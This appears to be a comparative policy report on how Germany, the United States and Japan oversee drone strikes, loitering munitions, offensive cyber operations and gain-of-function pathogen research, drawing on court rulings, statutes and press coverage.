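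The government appealed, and in November 2020 the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig restored the Cologne court's dismissal of the case. It agreed that Germany could owe protection to foreigners abroad, but set stricter conditions. Relaying a signal was purely technical, so the duty could arise only if someone in Germany also made decisions that mattered to a strike, for example by evaluating information. The family also had to show enough past violations for the court to expect more. The court also found that the government had done enough in any case by consulting the Americans and obtaining their assurance that they respected German law at Ramstein. Such measures would breach the duty only if they were obviously unsuitable.

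Talmon concluded that the ruling made such a case practically impossible to win. The family needed to know whom the Americans had aimed at and why, and the court thought American agencies were highly unlikely to help provide those facts.

### The Constitutional Court's test

Two of the plaintiffs took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled on 15 July 2025. It held that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the law of war, including in cases that involve other countries. An individual cannot sue on the strength of this mandate alone. It becomes a duty that a particular person can enforce only when two conditions hold:

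1. The danger has a sufficient connection to German public authority. German state bodies must have made a specific contribution "of some weight", which judges assess from all the circumstances.
2. There is a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate the rules of the law of war or human rights that protect life.

In the commentary *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, law professors Frau and Brunner (2026) stress that occasional violations by an ally are not enough to meet the second condition. Past violations alone do not prove the risk, but they can point to it, as can reports by human rights organisations or rulings by international courts. Judges must also give substantial weight to the German government's view of the law if that view is tenable.

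| | Münster, 2019 | Leipzig, 2020 | Constitutional Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the relay station connect Germany to the strikes closely enough? | Yes | Not by itself | Apparently yes |
| What did the family have to show about the strikes? | Weighty signs that some were unlawful | Enough past violations to expect more | A serious risk of systematic violations |
| Had the government done enough? | No | Yes | Not decided |

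The complaint failed on the second condition. The dispute was over which members of an armed group an army may attack when they are not fighting. The United States counts anyone who belongs to the group by formal membership or by function. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a narrower view and generally requires direct participation in hostilities. The Constitutional Court found the American view tenable, without deciding which view was right, and therefore concluded that the German government could reasonably regard it as tenable too. *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), published in Alpmann Schmidt's journal for law students, reprints these passages of the decision.

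This reasoning gives the government wide latitude, because a violation hardly counts as systematic if the other state can point to a defensible reading of the law. The Münster judges had looked for evidence of how the Americans applied their criteria in practice, whereas the Constitutional Court concentrated on whether the criteria themselves were defensible. That test makes it easier for a government to defend itself against a bereaved family's claim.

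The ruling still established, in the family's favour, that foreigners abroad can invoke the Basic Law against Germany's part in another state's strikes. The judges wrote only that the relay station "appears" to make Germany specially responsible, and they did not need to go further because the other condition was not met. Nor did they decide whether talks with Washington and an American assurance would have fulfilled Germany's duty. A future plaintiff could therefore argue that the Leipzig court was too lenient on this point, but would first have to show a systematic risk.

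Ahmed and Khaled bin Ali Jaber, the two complainants, called the ruling dangerous and disturbing, saying it suggested that countries that help with American killings bear no responsibility for dead civilians. Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supported them, was more hopeful. In ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025), he said the judgment set high hurdles but "leaves the door open for future cases". *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025), a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argued that the court had missed a chance to strengthen the duty by letting judges fully review the government's reading of international law.

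The next case gave Schüller's side little encouragement. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint from a Palestinian whose wife and infant daughter had died in Israeli attacks on Gaza. He wanted to stop Germany from licensing exports of tank parts to Israel. Frau and Brunner think the decision consolidated the Ramstein approach, because the judges cited it at length. But Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026), an article from ECCHR, which also supported this complaint, points out that the judges never applied the two conditions. They held that he had no standing to challenge the licences, and that Germany's export laws already met the general mandate to protect. ECCHR has an interest in the case, but it is right that the conditions will rarely help anyone if courts turn plaintiffs away before applying them.

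Germany therefore still allows the relay station to operate, and no court order constrains the government's dealings with Washington over it. The Münster order would have, but it never took effect because the government appealed.

### Buying loitering munitions in stages

In February 2026 the Bundestag considered a much larger purchase than the Heron's missiles. The defence ministry wanted tens of thousands of loitering munitions, or kamikaze drones, which circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it and explode. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, had only begun testing models from two German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence, in late 2025.

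On 25 February the Budget Committee approved first orders worth about €540 million, split equally between the two suppliers. It also cut the ceiling on future orders under the contracts from €4.3 billion to €2 billion, according to DroneXL (2026). Each supplier's contract is capped at €1 billion, and the ministry must get parliament's approval before it orders more, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026).

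The advantage of this method is that buying stops when an order reaches the ceiling unless the committee acts, which puts the burden on the ministry. Patrick Leahy's moratorium on American landmine exports, by contrast, lasted only as long as Congress kept renewing it. Committee members also get to see how the first munitions perform before they decide on the rest.

But the committee will not have to vote again for some time. Each company's first order was about €269 million, so the ministry can order some €730 million more from each before it reaches the limit. By then the army will have trained with the munitions and the companies will have built production lines, so the committee will find it harder to refuse. Germany also approved the Heron TP in stages, first the aircraft and then the missiles. Separating the decisions let the SPD delay the missiles for more than three years. But when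 it refused to approve them, the drones were due within months, and soldiers could say that only the weapon would be missing.

The committee's concerns in 2026, about wasting money and depending on the wrong supplier, were mostly different from the SPD's in 2020. The left-wing newspaper junge Welt attributed the limits to the speed of technical change, since new defences or tactics could make a munition obsolete within months. Members also argued about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. The Greens raised it in the committee, according to Grosswald's newsletter report *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. Table.Media's *Combat drone procurement* (2026) found that the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party were less worried about the stake than the defence ministry was.

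The two kinds of concern differ in what would have satisfied the objectors. In 2020, Walter-Borjans objected to what soldiers might do with armed drones, so the conditions of 2022 dealt with targets and missions. A cheaper missile would not have won him over. In 2026, proof that the munitions worked would probably have satisfied most of those who wanted a spending limit. The limit does not restrict whom soldiers may attack, although members who dislike the weapon can use the next vote to demand rules that do.

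The Bundestag's power over deployments also matters less for loitering munitions. It would have to consent if Germany sent soldiers armed with them to defend an ally. But if Germany itself were attacked, the vote declaring a state of defence would authorise the armed forces to fight at home and abroad, and members would have no separate mission mandate to which they could attach conditions on drones.

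## New powers for cyber operations in the United States and Japan

The American Congress and the Japanese Diet both voted to give their governments more freedom to conduct cyber operations, whereas members of the German parliament delayed a weapon that the armed forces wanted. Congress gave the military this freedom in 2018, but had to pass another law to see the secret directive on how the military would use it. The Diet passed its bills in 2025 after debating them for 39 hours and adding safeguards.

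### Entering other people's computers

An offensive cyber operation uses a network to disrupt, alter or damage somebody else's computers. Breaking in only to copy information is spying and does not count, though the break-in is much the same. Active cyber defence means acting against the systems an attacker is using, ideally before they do harm, instead of only strengthening one's own. It often uses the same methods as an offensive operation, but for protection.

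One example is the American response to Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Washington links to the Chinese state. The group had infected old routers in homes and small offices and used them to hide its intrusions into American infrastructure. In an operation announced in January 2024, American officials entered the routers remotely and deleted the malware. In *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* (2026), the blogger Jxck points out that the routers belonged to ordinary people, so entering them would normally look like illegal access. A court had authorized the operation, but an American court cannot give permission on behalf of another country.

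### Obama's directive and its leak

In October 2012, Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), a classified executive rule for cyber operations outside American government networks. Agencies needed the president's specific approval for any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States or serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. Officials from several departments reviewed proposals together and sent disagreements up to cabinet level. Agencies also needed the consent of countries where they expected an operation to have effects, except for self-defence, approved military action and cases the president exempted.

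The *Guardian* published the full text in June 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked it. The passage that drew the most attention required officials to list foreign targets where an offensive operation would be worth the risk. The leak showed the public how approval worked, but Obama kept the rules, which lasted until 2018.

Critics inside the government complained mainly that the process was too slow. In 2016 Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, prepared to wipe Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries. Officials reportedly spent weeks arguing over whether to warn those countries' governments, including Germany's. Commanders saw this as obstruction, but diplomats had reason to worry about how allies would react.

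### Congress and Trump loosen the rules

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, an annual law on military policy, became law on 13 August 2018. Section 1632 affirmed that the defence secretary may conduct cyber operations short of hostilities, including clandestine ones. It also classed clandestine military cyber operations as "traditional military activities", which are exempt from the rules for covert action. Those rules normally require the president to sign a written finding and inform the intelligence committees.

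Section 1642 covers Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. If the president and defence secretary determine that one of these countries is conducting an active, systematic and continuing campaign of cyberattacks against the United States, they may have Cyber Command take proportionate action in foreign networks to disrupt it.

That same month Donald Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified. According to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, the memorandum let the Pentagon and Cyber Command start operations without White House approval. The Pentagon's general counsel later described it more narrowly, as a delegation of defined authorities for time-sensitive operations. In November 2018, during the midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off the internet access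 of a Russian company that ran online influence campaigns. Trump confirmed the operation in 2020.

Congress had wanted this change. In 2022 the chairs of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to advise on cyber strategy, wrote to Joe Biden about the 2018 act. In their letter, in WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*, they said Congress had meant the United States to be "more agile and forward" in offensive operations. They were trying to stop Biden from tightening the rules, so they had an interest in describing Congress's intentions this way, but the text of section 1642 supports them. The act probably did not cause the directive, because the two came only days apart, but legislators and the White House were moving in the same direction.

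Congress also loosened its own supervision of military cyber operations. A 2017 act had required the defence secretary to report sensitive ones to the defence committees within 48 hours. The act for fiscal year 2020 limited that duty to operations with medium or high risk. Ravert concludes that most cyber operations now escape all three usual checks: the War Powers Resolution, the covert action law and the 48-hour notice. The defence department decides how risky an operation is, so it has a large say in which operations Congress hears about.

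### A law to see a memorandum

Congress had widened the military's authority but could not find out how the president had told the military to use it. In July 2019, Roll Call reported that the White House had withheld NSPM-13 from the committees for nearly a year. That month, the House voted to demand every presidential memorandum on the Pentagon's cyber operations. The demand passed by voice vote in a package of amendments that were expected to be uncontroversial.

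A spokeswoman for the House Armed Services Committee said the refusal "severely impairs" Congress's ability to judge cyber threats. A senior administration official replied that the rules had been available and that "no one took us up on it", according to Input's *The White House is broadening the country's use of cyber weaponry*. Both chambers then voted to require access, which is hard to explain if the rules had been available. The final act, passed that December, gave the president 30 days to let the committees read the documents.

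Members of Congress had read the memorandum by March 2020. Jim Langevin, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on cyber operations, complained that the administration had taken more than 17 months to hand it over, but said he was "now more confident that the necessary checks are in place", as MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy* reported. This is decent evidence that the directive contains real limits, since Langevin had good reason to criticise it, but the public cannot verify his assessment.

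### The American position since 2021

The Biden administration began a review of NSPM-13 involving several departments. In May 2022 Mike Gallagher, a Republican who was one of the Solarium chairs, urged Biden not to change the policy, arguing that Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed why the military needed "speed and agility" in cyberspace, WisPolitics reported. Later that year, press reports said the Pentagon would keep most of its delegated authority. The Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy also kept the two ideas behind the 2018 change, "persistent engagement" (constant contact with hostile hackers) and "defend forward" (disrupting them in foreign networks).

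American policies on landmines and drone strikes changed whenever the White House changed party. NSPM-13 was just as easy to cancel but largely survived, most likely because legislators of both parties supported it and because Biden would have acted against the evident purpose of a statute by going back to something like PPD-20.

Trump went further on 12 August 2026, when he signed a memorandum to let vetted American companies take part in operations against foreign cybercriminals. The companies may conduct surveillance and "cyber effects" operations, according to eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). The attorney general and the homeland security secretary each appoint one of the programme's two directors, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A company needs the government's express written approval before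 an operation that affects someone's computers, so it cannot "hack back" on its own when attacked. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, another law firm's analysis, compares this procedure to the one in NSPM-13.

In late 2026 the US military works under the broad authority that Congress passed in 2018. A separate programme brings in private firms, but it was set up by executive rule, so the next president can end it. Unlike NSPM-13, the 2026 memorandum is public, and lawyers were analysing its terms within days.

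### Why Japan needed a law

Article 21 of Japan's 1947 constitution protects the secrecy of communications. Japanese law extends this protection beyond the content of messages to records of who contacted whom and when. Hackers usually work through chains of hijacked computers, many of them abroad, and investigators need the records of those connections to find the computers controlling the others. In 2024, 99.4 percent of the attack traffic that Japan's police observed came from foreign addresses.

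Japanese officials also had no authority to enter an attacker's server once they had found it, and a law against unauthorised access made it risky to try. The United States, Britain and Australia had large signals intelligence agencies that could move into cyber operations. Japan's intelligence services and armed forces, by contrast, had kept to defensive roles since the Second World War, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*.

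In December 2022 Japan's cabinet adopted a national security strategy that promised cyber capabilities equal to or better than those of the leading Western countries. It called for active cyber defence, including the use of communications data and powers to enter and disable attackers' servers. In 2023 hackers stole emails from the government's cybersecurity centre and ransomware shut down the port of Nagoya, which made the new powers easier to justify to the public.

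The government gave the constitutional problem to a panel of 17 experts, including law professors, a telecommunications executive and a newspaper president. In its November 2024 report, the panel accepted that the public welfare could justify limits on the secrecy of communications, but wanted an independent body to supervise the government (Jiji Press, *政府有識者会議、通信監視へ法整備を 日本・外国間も対象*). It also advised against analysing the essential content of communications, such as the text of an email.

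The cabinet sent two bills to the Diet on 7 February 2025. The governing parties had lost their lower house majority the previous October, so they needed opposition votes there, which came from the Constitutional Democrats, the Democratic Party for the People and the Japan Innovation Party. The lower house passed the bills on 8 April and the upper house on 16 May. Japan Press Weekly's *Cyber defense bill becomes law, allowing gov’t to collect information without consent* (2025) reports that the Communist Party and Reiwa voted against them.

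### What the Diet changed

The National Cybersecurity Office, part of the Cabinet Secretariat, marks three amendments by the lower house in *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), its overview of the laws.

- The government must use its powers only as far as necessary and must not unduly restrict the secrecy of communications.
- The supervisory commission's reports to the Diet must include nine specific items, including how many requests it received and how many it approved.
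- The government must review parts of the system, including its use of communications data, about three years after the data powers take effect.

The first of the amendments mostly repeats what the constitution already required, though it gives the commission and the courts a text to cite. The reporting duty is likely to matter more. The commission must count requests and approvals separately, so legislators can work out how often it refuses. It must also count the cases in which officials acted before notifying it, which would reveal a habit of claiming emergencies.

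Opposition members also feared that police would use the data in ordinary criminal investigations. The parties that supported the bill attached a resolution asking that the data be used only for cyber defence, according to Communications of the ACM's *Securing Japan from Online Attacks*. Such a resolution does not bind the government.

The government gave up little in these changes, since none of them removed a power it had asked for. But it had designed the bills with such objections in mind, and they already excluded domestic communications and provided for an independent commission. In Putnam's terms, the cabinet had estimated its domestic win-set before it chose a text.

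### What the commission can refuse

The commission has a chair and four members, whom the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses. It decides on three kinds of request:

1. The government wants to copy traffic that passes through Japan between two foreign countries, and it has no other practical way to understand an attack.
2. The government wants to copy traffic entering or leaving Japan that it suspects of links to an attack.
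3. The police or the armed forces want to enter and disable a computer used in an attack, whether in Japan or abroad.

The commission must approve a request without delay if it finds the request justified, so it can refuse one it finds unjustified. These powers do not cover traffic between two points in Japan. Software, not people, must sort the copied data. It keeps only technical information relevant to an attack, such as internet addresses and commands, and deletes the rest immediately. The government can also get traffic by agreement with infrastructure companies. This does not require the commission's prior approval, but the commission inspects how the government handles the data.

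In an emergency, officials who have no time to ask the commission before disabling a computer may act and notify it promptly afterwards. The commission can then only make recommendations. Attacks move quickly, so officials may often have a plausible reason to use this exception.

In Japan, police officers designated by the head of the national police carry out most operations. The prime minister can order the armed forces to join them against a highly organised attack from abroad on important systems, if the forces' skills or information are indispensable. Military personnel can also protect the computers of American forces in the country. Officials must consult the foreign minister before acting against a computer abroad. In December 2025 the National Security Council added, in *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), that it would discuss the overall plan for any operation against foreign computers.

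The powers arrive in stages.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Reorganised cyber offices in the government |
| 1 April 2026 | The supervisory commission |
| 1 October 2026 | Infrastructure operators' duty to report attacks, and powers to disable computers |
| By 23 November 2027 | Powers to collect and analyse communications data |

For about a year, Japan is allowed to disable a hostile server but cannot use the traffic data that would help find it. In the meantime, it depends on companies' reports, allied governments and its own monitoring. In *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), the security company Recorded Future expects the main practical limit on the new system to be the difficulty of quickly connecting clues from these sources.

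Within weeks of the October start, politicians were asking for more powers. After a wave of attacks, including one on the internet company GMO, the opposition leader Yuichiro Tamaki said on 27 October that the system might already be obsolete because attackers used AI without restrictions. He proposed an "Active Cyber Defence 2.0" (日本時事新聞, *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起*, 2026). The government announced an emergency package on 6 November. Four days later Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for cyber security, said the government was about to start studying whether to analyse purely domestic traffic (日本時事新聞, *国内で完結する通信を分析対象にするか「これから検討」*, 2026).

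### A secret directive and a public statute

Both countries had to decide who may approve a break-in on a foreign computer, and how much risk that person may take.

| | United States, NSPM-13 | Japan, 2025 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the rule | The president | The Diet, which amended the cabinet's bills |
| Can the public read it? | No | Yes |
| Who approves an operation | Military leaders, within limits the president sets | Police or defence chiefs, with the commission's approval except in emergencies |
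| Is there a check outside the executive? | Committees read the rule and hear about riskier operations afterwards | The commission decides beforehand, and the Diet receives its reports |
| Who can change it? | Any president | The Diet |

The American method is faster. NSPM-13 took effect in the month it replaced PPD-20, while Japan took almost four years to go from its strategy to its first power to disable a server. Secrecy may also keep adversaries from learning exactly what would provoke a response. Ravert adds that if China learned that Americans were inside one of its networks, it would look for ways to shut them out.

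That is a good reason to hide particular operations, but a weaker reason to hide who approves them. Japan published its procedure, though Jxck notes that the government will not announce individual cases. The American government could publish at least the approval steps in NSPM-13 without revealing a target. It has not explained why the classified memorandum needs more secrecy than the published programme for private companies.

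Japan's public statute leaves some matters to guidelines that its National Security Council wrote in 2025 and can change without a vote. The United States also has public statutes, in sections 1632 and 1642, but they are too broad to show much about how the military uses its authority. The two countries differ even less on surveillance, because a public statute and a special court have long governed much American collection of foreigners' communications.

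### Sovereignty and the UN norms

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States and Japan, agreed at the United Nations on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. Two are relevant to these powers, and they say that a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure through cyber operations that break international law, or knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms, and a working group open to every UN member reaffirmed them in 2021 and 2025.

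The norms are not binding and do not settle when a state may enter a computer in another country. That depends on sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, and the two governments hold different views on it.

The State Department's legal adviser argued in 2016 that a remote operation on a computer abroad does not automatically break international law, though some operations might. In March 2020, after NSPM-13 was adopted in 2018, the Pentagon's general counsel went a little further, saying that states had not shown enough agreement in practice to establish a general ban on such operations. The American submission to UN experts in 2021 returned to roughly the 2016 wording. Because the permissive view predates NSPM-13, the directive cannot have caused it, though it made the view more useful.

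The United States kept endorsing the UN norms throughout. In June 2019, the *New York Times* reported that American forces had placed malicious code in Russia's power grid, which Trump denied. Placing code without causing damage might not breach the norm on infrastructure, but other governments could make the same argument about Volt Typhoon's intrusions into American systems.

Japan's foreign ministry took a stricter line in May 2021, when it said that states must not violate one another's sovereignty through cyber operations. The 2025 laws did not change that position, but the government plans to rely on an exception. The National Cybersecurity Office argues that even if disabling a foreign server infringes sovereignty, Japan can invoke legal doctrines such as necessity. Necessity excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent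 danger and does not seriously harm the other state's essential interests.

This is consistent on paper, and the foreign minister is supposed to check that each operation qualifies. But necessity is meant for rare emergencies, while the National Security Council expects to act mostly against computers abroad and to plan for campaigns of attacks. If such operations become routine, Japan will find it hard to call each one the only available means. It would then have to find another justification or move towards the American view. A domestic law would have changed Japan's formal position, but only several years after the Diet passed it.

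### Surveillance and escalation

The lawyer Yuichi Kaido opposed the Japanese bills in *能動的サイバー防御法案は、インターネット常時監視法案・サイバー版先制攻撃法案だ!* (2025), a presentation to citizens and legislators. He called them a plan for constant surveillance of the internet and a cyber version of a pre-emptive strike, which he considered unconstitutional. He asked whether the government had seriously considered an October 2024 decision by the German Constitutional Court, which found parts of Germany's monitoring of cross-border traffic for cyber threats unconstitutional.

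Kaido also doubted that the police would respect the limits. He cited the case of Ohkawara Kakohki, a machinery maker whose executives Tokyo police arrested in 2020 over exports that turned out to be lawful. One of them fell ill in detention and died before prosecutors dropped the case. The case did not involve cyber powers, but it is a fair reason to want a supervisor from outside the police.

In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025), an expert witness who testified on the bill replied that there was "no compelling basis" for expecting a breach of the constitution, citing the automatic filter, the independent commission and the exclusion of domestic traffic. These safeguards answer the fear that officials will read people's emails, but they are less reassuring about records of who contacts whom, which the secrecy of communications also protects.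 The minister's announcement of November 2026 weakens the reply further, because the government has not yet collected any data under the law and is already considering whether to drop one of the safeguards.

The other side may not see a defensive operation as defensive, which could lead to escalation. The American scholars Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, whom Ravert cites, warned that states were coming closer to causing death and major destruction outside wartime, and that one might do so by mistake. Allies may also resent finding American operators in their networks. TV Asahi reported in *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026) that a senior figure in Japan's administration had compared the new powers to the ability to strike enemy bases, a comparison unlikely to reassure China.

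Supporters of persistent engagement reply that hackers already attack every day and will have less time to do so if they must defend their own networks. They expect this to make conflict less intense. Deleting malware from a hijacked router is far less provocative than damaging a power station, and Japan's law limits officials to measures normally necessary to prevent harm. No American operation since 2018 is publicly known to have started an armed conflict. This is some evidence for the supporters' view, but secrecy hides near misses as well as successes.

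Neither side can yet show whether the strategy reduces attacks. Healey complained that the Pentagon had set no measure of success, so a future general could always say that victory needed more money and fewer limits. Japan has the same gap. The commission must publish how many operations it approves, but nobody has to report whether the attacks stopped.

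## Dangerous pathogen research and biological weapons inspections

Congress has never passed a general law on whether scientists may make a virus more dangerous. American governments have controlled this research mainly through conditions on federal funding, which they have changed repeatedly since 2012 and which have not covered most privately funded work. The difficulty of checking private laboratories also helps to explain why the United States refused in 2001 to accept international inspections for biological weapons. A later president from the other party upheld that decision.

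### What the scientists disagree about

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or other microbe so that it can do something new, or do something better. The changes that worry people make the microbe more harmful, help it spread or let it infect new species. Scientists do this research to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Much gain-of-function work is harmless, and the dispute is over a small number of experiments on pathogens that could start a pandemic.

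Supporters say these experiments show which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps prevent and treat illness. Opponents say that safer methods can provide most of the same knowledge, and that one infected laboratory worker could set off the pandemic the work was supposed to prevent.

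They also disagree about the odds. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and the physician Tom Inglesby estimated that a year of such flu work in one high-containment laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting one. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who did such work, estimated that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ more than a million-fold, largely because Lipsitch and Inglesby used accident records from American laboratories in general, while Fouchier accounted for the extra precautions in his own. No one can check either figure against experience, because there is no useful record of accidents this rare.

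### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had funded both teams, and both sent their results to leading journals.

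The US government had a panel of outside experts to advise on such cases, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December 2011 the board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, but it could not force them to. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind, which they then extended to a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions and backed publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his manuscript abroad.

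In the week of the board's second vote, the American government issued its first general policy on "dual use" research, which could help someone make a weapon as well as a medicine. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that two more documents followed in February 2013, a month after the flu researchers ended their pause in research.

### Two campaigns and a pause

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had several embarrassing accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the National Institutes of Health campus.

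That July Lipsitch and others formed the Cambridge Working Group, which called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively assessed the risks. Within weeks Vincent Racaniello, a Columbia University virologist, and other researchers responded by forming Scientists for Science, which argued that laboratories could do the work safely under existing rules. Each side gathered well over a hundred signatures. Flu researchers had agreed among themselves to a halt in 2012, but now the profession was publicly split and could not settle the matter on its own.

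On 17 October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious, and asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The moratorium applied only to funding, and the NIH later exempted some projects. It lasted until December 2017, while consultants assessed the risks and the advisory board drew up recommendations.

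The health department replaced the pause with a review by a departmental committee of any proposal likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. But the committee saw only the proposals that the funding agency, the NIH, sent it, and by early 2023 it had reviewed only a handful. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how, in mid-2016, during the pause, an informal group of NIH scientists let through a proposal for coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology without deeper checks. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research, so its account of the emails is hostile, but the weakness it describes was real, since the officials screening the proposals worked for the agency that funded them.

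### The policy of 2024 and the order that cancelled it

The pandemic, and the argument over whether it had begun in a laboratory, made the question more politically important than ever. In early 2023 the advisory board recommended much wider oversight, and many virologists protested. In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy that covered more experiments than before but was narrower than the board's proposal, as reported in Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy merged the separate oversight systems for dual-use and gain-of-function research and gave universities a year to prepare.

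Scientists who had been on opposite sides both liked the policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave it an A minus, though he was disappointed that the public would learn little about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who worried about impeding useful research, was also largely positive. The policy's drafters had found a text that both camps could accept, or in Putnam's terms, one inside both win-sets.

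The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May Donald Trump signed an executive order directing his science office to revise or replace it. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), accuses the Biden administration of recklessness. It tells agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to end funding for such research in China and other countries of concern. Two days later the NIH stopped accepting applications for such work and withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy. Universities had already written procedures to comply with it, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it was unclear which of the old categories would survive.

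Lipsitch supported the order cautiously. Other researchers told *Science* that the order's vague, broad wording could stop studies with small risks and large benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, saw promise in the order but warned that it threatened work the country needed to prepare for pandemics (*Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*).

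### The replacement

The order gave officials 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to produce a new policy. They finished the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The policy prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, helping it spread, letting it infect new hosts, weakening immunity to it and recreating an extinct one. The ban applies to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied on lists. It also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might not recognise.

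Research that only "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes can still receive funding. The applicant's institution must assess the risks and write a plan to prevent the forbidden outcome, and a single government review board then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the ban the first explicit prohibition of such research. The 2014 pause had stopped funding for some of the same work, but only temporarily and only for three kinds of virus.

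Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said officials might apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. Both comments appear in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The policy's text supports Lipsitch's complaint. Under a footnote, officials are to weigh a study's benefits for medicine against its possible harms, so the ban depends on a judgement on which reasonable reviewers could differ.

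That vagueness, combined with the penalties, gives university lawyers a strong reason to advise against experiments they are unsure about. Scientists must attest in writing whether their work falls under the ban, and the government may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that say it does not. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future grants. Each grant must also state that compliance is "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages and lets private whistleblowers sue.

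Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 were still on hold, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to a September 2026 article on the Chinese site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd focus for a policy on pandemics. In its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised to release the projects once agencies had published their guidance and set up the review board. The policy sets two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days (17 November) and 180 days (January 2027). In mid-November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. The replacement policy had therefore appeared by December 2026, but the system it describes was probably not yet working.

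| Measure | Who moved it | What it covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, March 2012 | White House and health officials, during the H5N1 dispute | Federally funded work on 15 listed agents | Until the 2026 policy replaced it |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | White House, after laboratory accidents and the scientists' campaigns | New funding for some work on flu, SARS and MERS | Three years |
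| Departmental review, December 2017 | Health department, on the advisory board's and White House's advice | Funding for potential pandemic pathogens made more dangerous | Until the 2026 policy replaced it |
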